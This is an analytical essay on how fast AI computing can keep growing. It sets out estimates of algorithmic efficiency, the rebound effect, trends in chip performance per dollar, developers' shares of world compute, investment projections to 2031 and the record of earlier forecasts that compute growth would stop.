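*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much compute went into developing each. It gives the best evidence that researchers can develop better algorithms without much hardware, because about half of the innovations could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. However, the compute required for the more demanding innovations was doubling every year, and the count gives minor adjustments the same weight as major ones.

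*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, provides the best evidence on the other side. An earlier estimate was that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but when the researchers removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Most of the historical gain came from that one change and appeared only in large models, so the transformer would have saved far less compute if training runs had stayed small.

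Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the effect is small from one year to the next. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company runs the new methods on only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Growth in compute has inflated the estimate, but most of the gain would have come without it.

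Davidson's conclusion depends on a guess about how companies measure their progress, which the companies could confirm or refute by publishing both figures. It also covers only the use of a new method on a final model, but researchers need chips to test ideas too. Together, these studies suggest that a freeze on new hardware would slow efficiency gains without stopping them.

AI systems that do research could change this balance. Pachocki thinks AI might bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. Automated research would be well suited to improving training text, because an AI can try one collection after another and measure the results. But each trial involves training a model, so running more of these systems would require more chips.

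### The rebound effect

Using the best AI has not become cheaper, even though the price of a given ability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a leading model became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, and that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on the reasoning test ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending per question. Epoch AI explains that harder tasks often take more steps, so a model that can do them has to write more text.

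People also use AI more when it gets cheaper. This is the rebound effect, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's coal consumption. If a better algorithm cuts the compute and price of a task fivefold, and people then want ten times as many tasks, total demand for compute doubles.

| | Before | After, with enough new chips | After, with no new chips |
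|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per task | 10 units | 2 units | 2 units |
| Tasks completed | 1 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Total compute | 10 million units | 20 million units | 10 million units |

When each task takes a fifth as much compute but use grows tenfold, the total need for compute doubles. It would fall only if use grew less than fivefold. Without new chips, people can do five times as much as before, but they want to do ten times as much, so the shortage continues and sellers have to ration compute or raise its price.

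Recent use of AI looks more like the tenfold case. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But growth in customers' spending on AI services has slowed sharply, as reported above. If spending stopped growing, a fivefold fall in price would bring only a fivefold rise in use, and the need for compute would stay level.

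AI companies may be the customers least likely to limit their use. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). At that rate, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the trend can't continue for long. While it lasts, even a 13-fold improvement in efficiency over a year would offset less than four months of growth.

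## How long can AI computing keep growing at this pace?

AI computing can probably keep growing at close to its present pace for a few more years, but not for another ten. Cheaper chips account for less than half of the growth, and higher spending for the rest. Yearly investment would pass a tenth of world output around 2031 if it kept rising at its present rate. The leading AI companies have increased their computing even faster by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can't do indefinitely. Once companies reach these limits, growth would slow but not stop, because new chips would still do more work per dollar than old ones.

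### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Buyers get more compute when each dollar buys more or when they spend more dollars. In yearly factors,

growth in compute = growth in performance per dollar × growth in spending

By Epoch AI's figures for November 2026, performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year. The division then shows how fast spending has to rise:

- Compute for training frontier models grows 5-fold a year, so spending on it must grow 5 / 1.49 = 3.4-fold.
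- The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so spending on them must grow 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.7-fold.

Separate estimates are consistent with both results. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The quotients are approximate because the three trends start in different years (2020, 2024 and 2023). Epoch AI also gives a range for the growth in training compute, from four- to sixfold a year. Combined with the range for performance per dollar, that allows training budgets to grow between 2.4- and 4.4-fold a year.

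Developers have lengthened their training runs since 2020, so the number of chips per run has grown more slowly than the cost. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips uses twice as many chip-hours and costs twice as much.

Better technology accounted for more of the growth in capacity in earlier bottlenecks than it does in AI computing. The table compares the fibre boom with four years of AI growth at present rates.

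| | Total growth in four years | From better or cheaper technology | From buying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential capacity of US long-distance fibre, 1997–2001 | 500-fold | 100-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute in AI chips sold | 39-fold | 4.9-fold | 8-fold |
| Compute for frontier training | 625-fold | 4.9-fold | 127-fold |

Fibre network companies bought five times as much cable and got a hundredfold gain from the equipment at its ends. Frontier AI training is nearly the reverse, because developers get a fivefold gain from better chips and have to spend more to get the rest.

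*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardware became about 50,000 times faster in the decades after the 1960s and that neural networks grew in proportion. Because the computing a dollar could buy grew at a similar rate, the cost of running these networks hardly changed. That ended around 2012, when researchers began running models for longer on more machines.

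AI training compute is also growing unusually fast compared with other technologies. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, compares its fourfold yearly growth with the fastest stretches of other booms. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year between 1980 and 1987, solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year in the 2000s, and genome sequencing grew 3.3-fold a year.

Estimates of how fast the AI industry's total computing power is growing depend heavily on the years measured. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, while an earlier estimate for all major chip designers was 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The difference is partly due to 2023, when the success of ChatGPT made sales of computing power jump about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically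 significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, none of which appeared in recorded sales up to July 2026.

### Measuring performance per dollar

To get the 1.49-fold figure, Epoch AI adds up the chips sold in each quarter since the start of 2023:

performance per dollar = combined computing power of the chips sold / dollars spent on them

The data cover 24 kinds of chip, and dollar figures are in 2025 prices. Computing power here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits in each number scores no higher.

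This average moves in jumps because a chip's specifications stay fixed while it is on sale and its price changes little. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so computing per dollar improved only a few per cent a year while it dominated the market. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, offer 1.8 and 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the H100. Their share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later, and the average rose with it. Each generation brings a new circuit design and often a new manufacturing process. Adjusted for inflation, a GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance.

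The data contain only one large jump, so the estimated growth rate depends on how an analyst fits the curve. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year. Epoch AI gets 49% by fitting a trend to all 12 quarters rather than comparing only the first and last. At 40%, training budgets would have to grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

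Like a count of H100-equivalents, this measure relies on peak specifications, so it leaves out memory bandwidth, software and the links between chips. If a designer doubles a chip's arithmetic units but not its memory bandwidth, the chip scores twice as high but doesn't generate text any faster for a single user.

Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price, which includes Nvidia's large profit, but counts Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its margin, buyers could get more performance per dollar even without better chips. But even a 2.5-fold gain from lower margins would equal only about two years of growth at the usual rate, and it could happen only once.

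The figures also leave out servers, buildings and power equipment, though this probably matters less. The $55 billion site described earlier includes $35 billion for chips and $20 billion for everything else. A year later, chips with the same total compute cost $23.5 billion. If the other costs are proportional to the power the site draws, and chips do 40% more work per watt, those costs fall to $14.3 billion. A dollar then buys 1.46 times as much compute, close to the figure for chips alone.

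### Room to outgrow the industry

The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole as long as other companies use a large part of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in those two years, allowing for better chips. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled.

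The shares below compare Epoch AI's estimates for each developer with a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million | 6% |
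| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million | 4% |

Together the five developers used about 38% of the estimated 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers and uses such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the estimate of 16 million assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use. If the delay was two quarters, only 12 million were running, and the five developers' share was about half.

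Epoch AI's May 2026 argument is that this room could disappear within a few years. In its illustration, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world total triples. After t years,

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share is 36% after two years, 63% after four and 84% after five. It would reach 100% after about five and a half years, and the two companies could then grow only as fast as the world total.

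Developers will run out of room to increase their share of the world's computing power sooner if the industry slows. With sales of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total will eventually grow at that rate too. Two developers that kept quadrupling their compute each year would then go from 20% of the total to all of it in 3.4 years, or by the middle of 2029 if they started at the end of 2025. Expanding would get harder well before that, because much of the remaining capacity is under long contracts or earns its owners good money in other ways.

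An AI developer can expand without waiting for new chips by renting computing power from another developer. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal did not add to the world's supply of computing power.

A developer can also devote more of its compute to training. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. It could therefore increase the size of its largest run faster than its total compute grows for a while, but this would leave less compute for experiments or customers.

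### A trillion dollars a year

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can't keep quadrupling every year unless the whole industry's does. If compute per dollar keeps improving at its present rate of 1.49-fold a year, that requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49). Epoch AI expected total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' share at nearly $700 billion, some of which pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance.

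The projection below starts from $1 trillion in 2026 and assumes that world output is $110 trillion and grows 3% a year after inflation.

| Year | World output | Investment if compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year | Investment if it grows 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $110 trillion | $1 trillion (1%) | $1 trillion (1%) |
| 2027 | $113 trillion | $1.7 trillion (1.5%) | $2.7 trillion (2%) |
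| 2028 | $117 trillion | $2.8 trillion (2%) | $7.2 trillion (6%) |
| 2029 | $120 trillion | $4.7 trillion (4%) | $19 trillion (16%) |
| 2030 | $124 trillion | $7.9 trillion (6%) | $52 trillion (42%) |
| 2031 | $128 trillion | $13 trillion (10%) | $139 trillion (109%) |

Fourfold growth would require more than the world's entire output by 2031, and even the industry's present 2.5-fold growth would require 10% of it. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways, so at the 2.5-fold rate AI would need about two-fifths of all investment.

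Nobody knows at what share of economic output investors would stop. Spending on AI for 2026 equals about 3% of US output, though other countries bear part of the cost. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts the Manhattan Project at about 1% of US output and NASA at about 0.5% in the Apollo years. AI spending has therefore already passed what many people would once have thought possible. But the large cloud companies now use most of their operating profits for this investment. To keep raising it by 70% a year, they would soon have to borrow much more, find outside investors or earn far more from AI.

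### Longer waits for larger projects

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow before investors ran out of money, because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know whether a thousand times as much compute would pay for itself, so they expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before expanding again.

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
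| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment rises 10,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch AI therefore adds about a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in investment, although it gives eight months elsewhere in the same essay. At the time, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times moved the projected date to about 2035.

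Spending has so far sped up instead. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These companies ordered the next round of data centres before the last one had shown its full returns. Some construction has also gone faster than the essay expected. The essay projected late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion data centre, which Epoch AI now expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

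The argument may still prove right for the largest projects. The record for the biggest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion first, the record would take 14 months to rise from 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 to Hyperion's 3.7 million, which means doubling about every 11 months.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Warnings that AI compute would soon stop growing go back at least to 2018. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year, mainly because researchers paid for more chips. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years. It noted that hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, but it set no budget for a single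 run.

Carey replied two months later with explicit limits, starting from $10 million, the estimated cost of DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero. Since chips were getting cheaper only slowly, the cost of the largest project would grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company might pay up to $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and the US government up to $200 billion, or 1% of national output. Companies would reach their limit in about four years and the government in five or six. Much cheaper specialised hardware could extend the trend to ten years. Carey called these estimates upper bounds.

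The trend did end sooner. According to a 2021 post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest runs had not doubled in the almost three years since OpenAI's article. The old trend would have meant about ten doublings. Money can't have been the obstacle, since even GPT-3 cost only about $5 million to train in 2020, far below Carey's limits.

Thompson and colleagues reached a pessimistic conclusion by a different route, using 1,058 research papers to estimate how much extra compute each improvement in accuracy took. In image recognition, compute grew with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much (2⁹ = 512). A second measure, based on the hardware used, gave a power of about 14. At that rate, cutting the error rate on the ImageNet test from 11.5% to 5% would take about 100,000 times as much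 compute and cost $100 billion. They named no maximum budget but called such costs prohibitive, and concluded that progress along existing lines was "rapidly becoming economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable".

The $100 billion estimate assumes the hardware and methods of 2020. In the same data, three years of better algorithms improved results as much as a tenfold increase in compute, so six years would match a 100-fold increase. Chips also became about five times as cost-effective over six years, if performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years. Together these gains would reduce the cost to around $200 million by 2026. Thompson and colleagues doubted that better algorithms helped the best systems as much as ordinary ones, so the true figure could be much higher. They were right that AI would need more efficient methods, but developers have also increased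 the compute used in the largest training runs about 10,000-fold since 2020.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, priced OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend at Google's cloud rates. On that trend, the largest model would cost more than the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022, and more than the entire annual output of the US economy by June 2026. Each halving of chip prices would delay these dates by only 3.4 months. Even if performance per dollar doubled every two years, the largest model would cost more than annual US output by May 2027.

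Lohn and Musser suggested a budget limit of $13 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, because nobody was likely to spend that much on a single model in the near term. They expected the trend to break within two to three years and suspected that it already had. They correctly expected growth to slow instead of ending abruptly. They were less accurate in expecting progress to rely far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, since developers have had both.

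The slowdown is easy to underestimate because growth remained fast. AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations in 2017. xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI has estimated, used about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, or 3,000 times as many. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 170 million-fold.

In 2024, Epoch AI examined power, chip production, training data and the delays that limit how quickly a very large training run can finish. It concluded that training compute could technically keep growing fourfold a year to 2030, which would allow a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI took growing investment into account but assessed what was possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. Its later report *AI in 2030* estimated that the largest models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. CNAS (2024) thought companies the size of today's technology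 giants could pay for about a million times as much "effective compute" as GPT-4 had used. This measure includes improvements in algorithms.

These more optimistic forecasts have held up so far. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take 400 times as much compute as Grok 4 did. Reaching that size by the end of 2030 requires compute to grow threefold a year, which is slower than the fivefold annual growth since 2020. But the forecast period is not over, and its most expensive years are still to come.

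Carey extended a growth rate until it exceeded a budget, as did Lohn and Musser. This method shows the latest date a trend can end, but not when it will actually end or what will replace it. The 11.5-fold trend ended years before it reached anyone's budget, and fivefold growth followed. The table comparing investment with world output has the same weakness, so its dates are better read as the latest possible dates than as predictions.

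### Could AI pay for its own growth?

All these limits rest on the assumption that the economy grows at about its usual rate. It could grow faster if AI did a large share of the work people do now, and the extra output would leave more to invest. *AI in 2030* argues that investments of hundreds of billions of dollars could be justified if AI automates significant parts of the economy. GATE, an economic model built around this idea, implies that the best amount to invest in AI today would be $25 trillion. Epoch AI calls that result dubious, partly because the returns are uncertain.

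Faster economic growth would help less than one might expect. Suppose investment in AI levels off at a fixed share of world output. Then

growth in compute sold = growth in performance per dollar × growth of the economy

If the economy grew 3% a year, compute sold would grow 1.53-fold a year. If AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, far faster than it has ever been, compute sold would grow 1.94-fold. Sustaining the present 2.5-fold rate would require the world economy to grow 68% a year, and fourfold growth would require 168%. Carey likewise concluded that the faster trend of 2018 could last much beyond a decade only if output grew tenfold or more each year.

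AI might instead make chips improve faster, by designing better ones or running factories more efficiently. If performance per dollar doubled every year, spending would need to grow only 25% a year for compute to grow 2.5-fold a year. Spending that started at 1% of world output could grow at that rate for more than a decade before reaching 10%. Sales data through 2025 show no sign of such a change, but they end before most of the recent advances in AI research.

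If none of this happens, growth slows without reaching what Epoch AI calls a "wall". Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute after a year in which the total tripled, so buyers added 67 of them that year. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.49-fold a year, the same annual spending then buys about 100 new units in the first year, 149 in the second and 222 in the third. If no old chips wear out, the total doubles in the first year, grows 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, and its annual growth gradually approaches 1.49-fold. After three years, the world would have 5.7 times as much AI compute as at the start. Even if chips also stopped improving, it would have three times as much.
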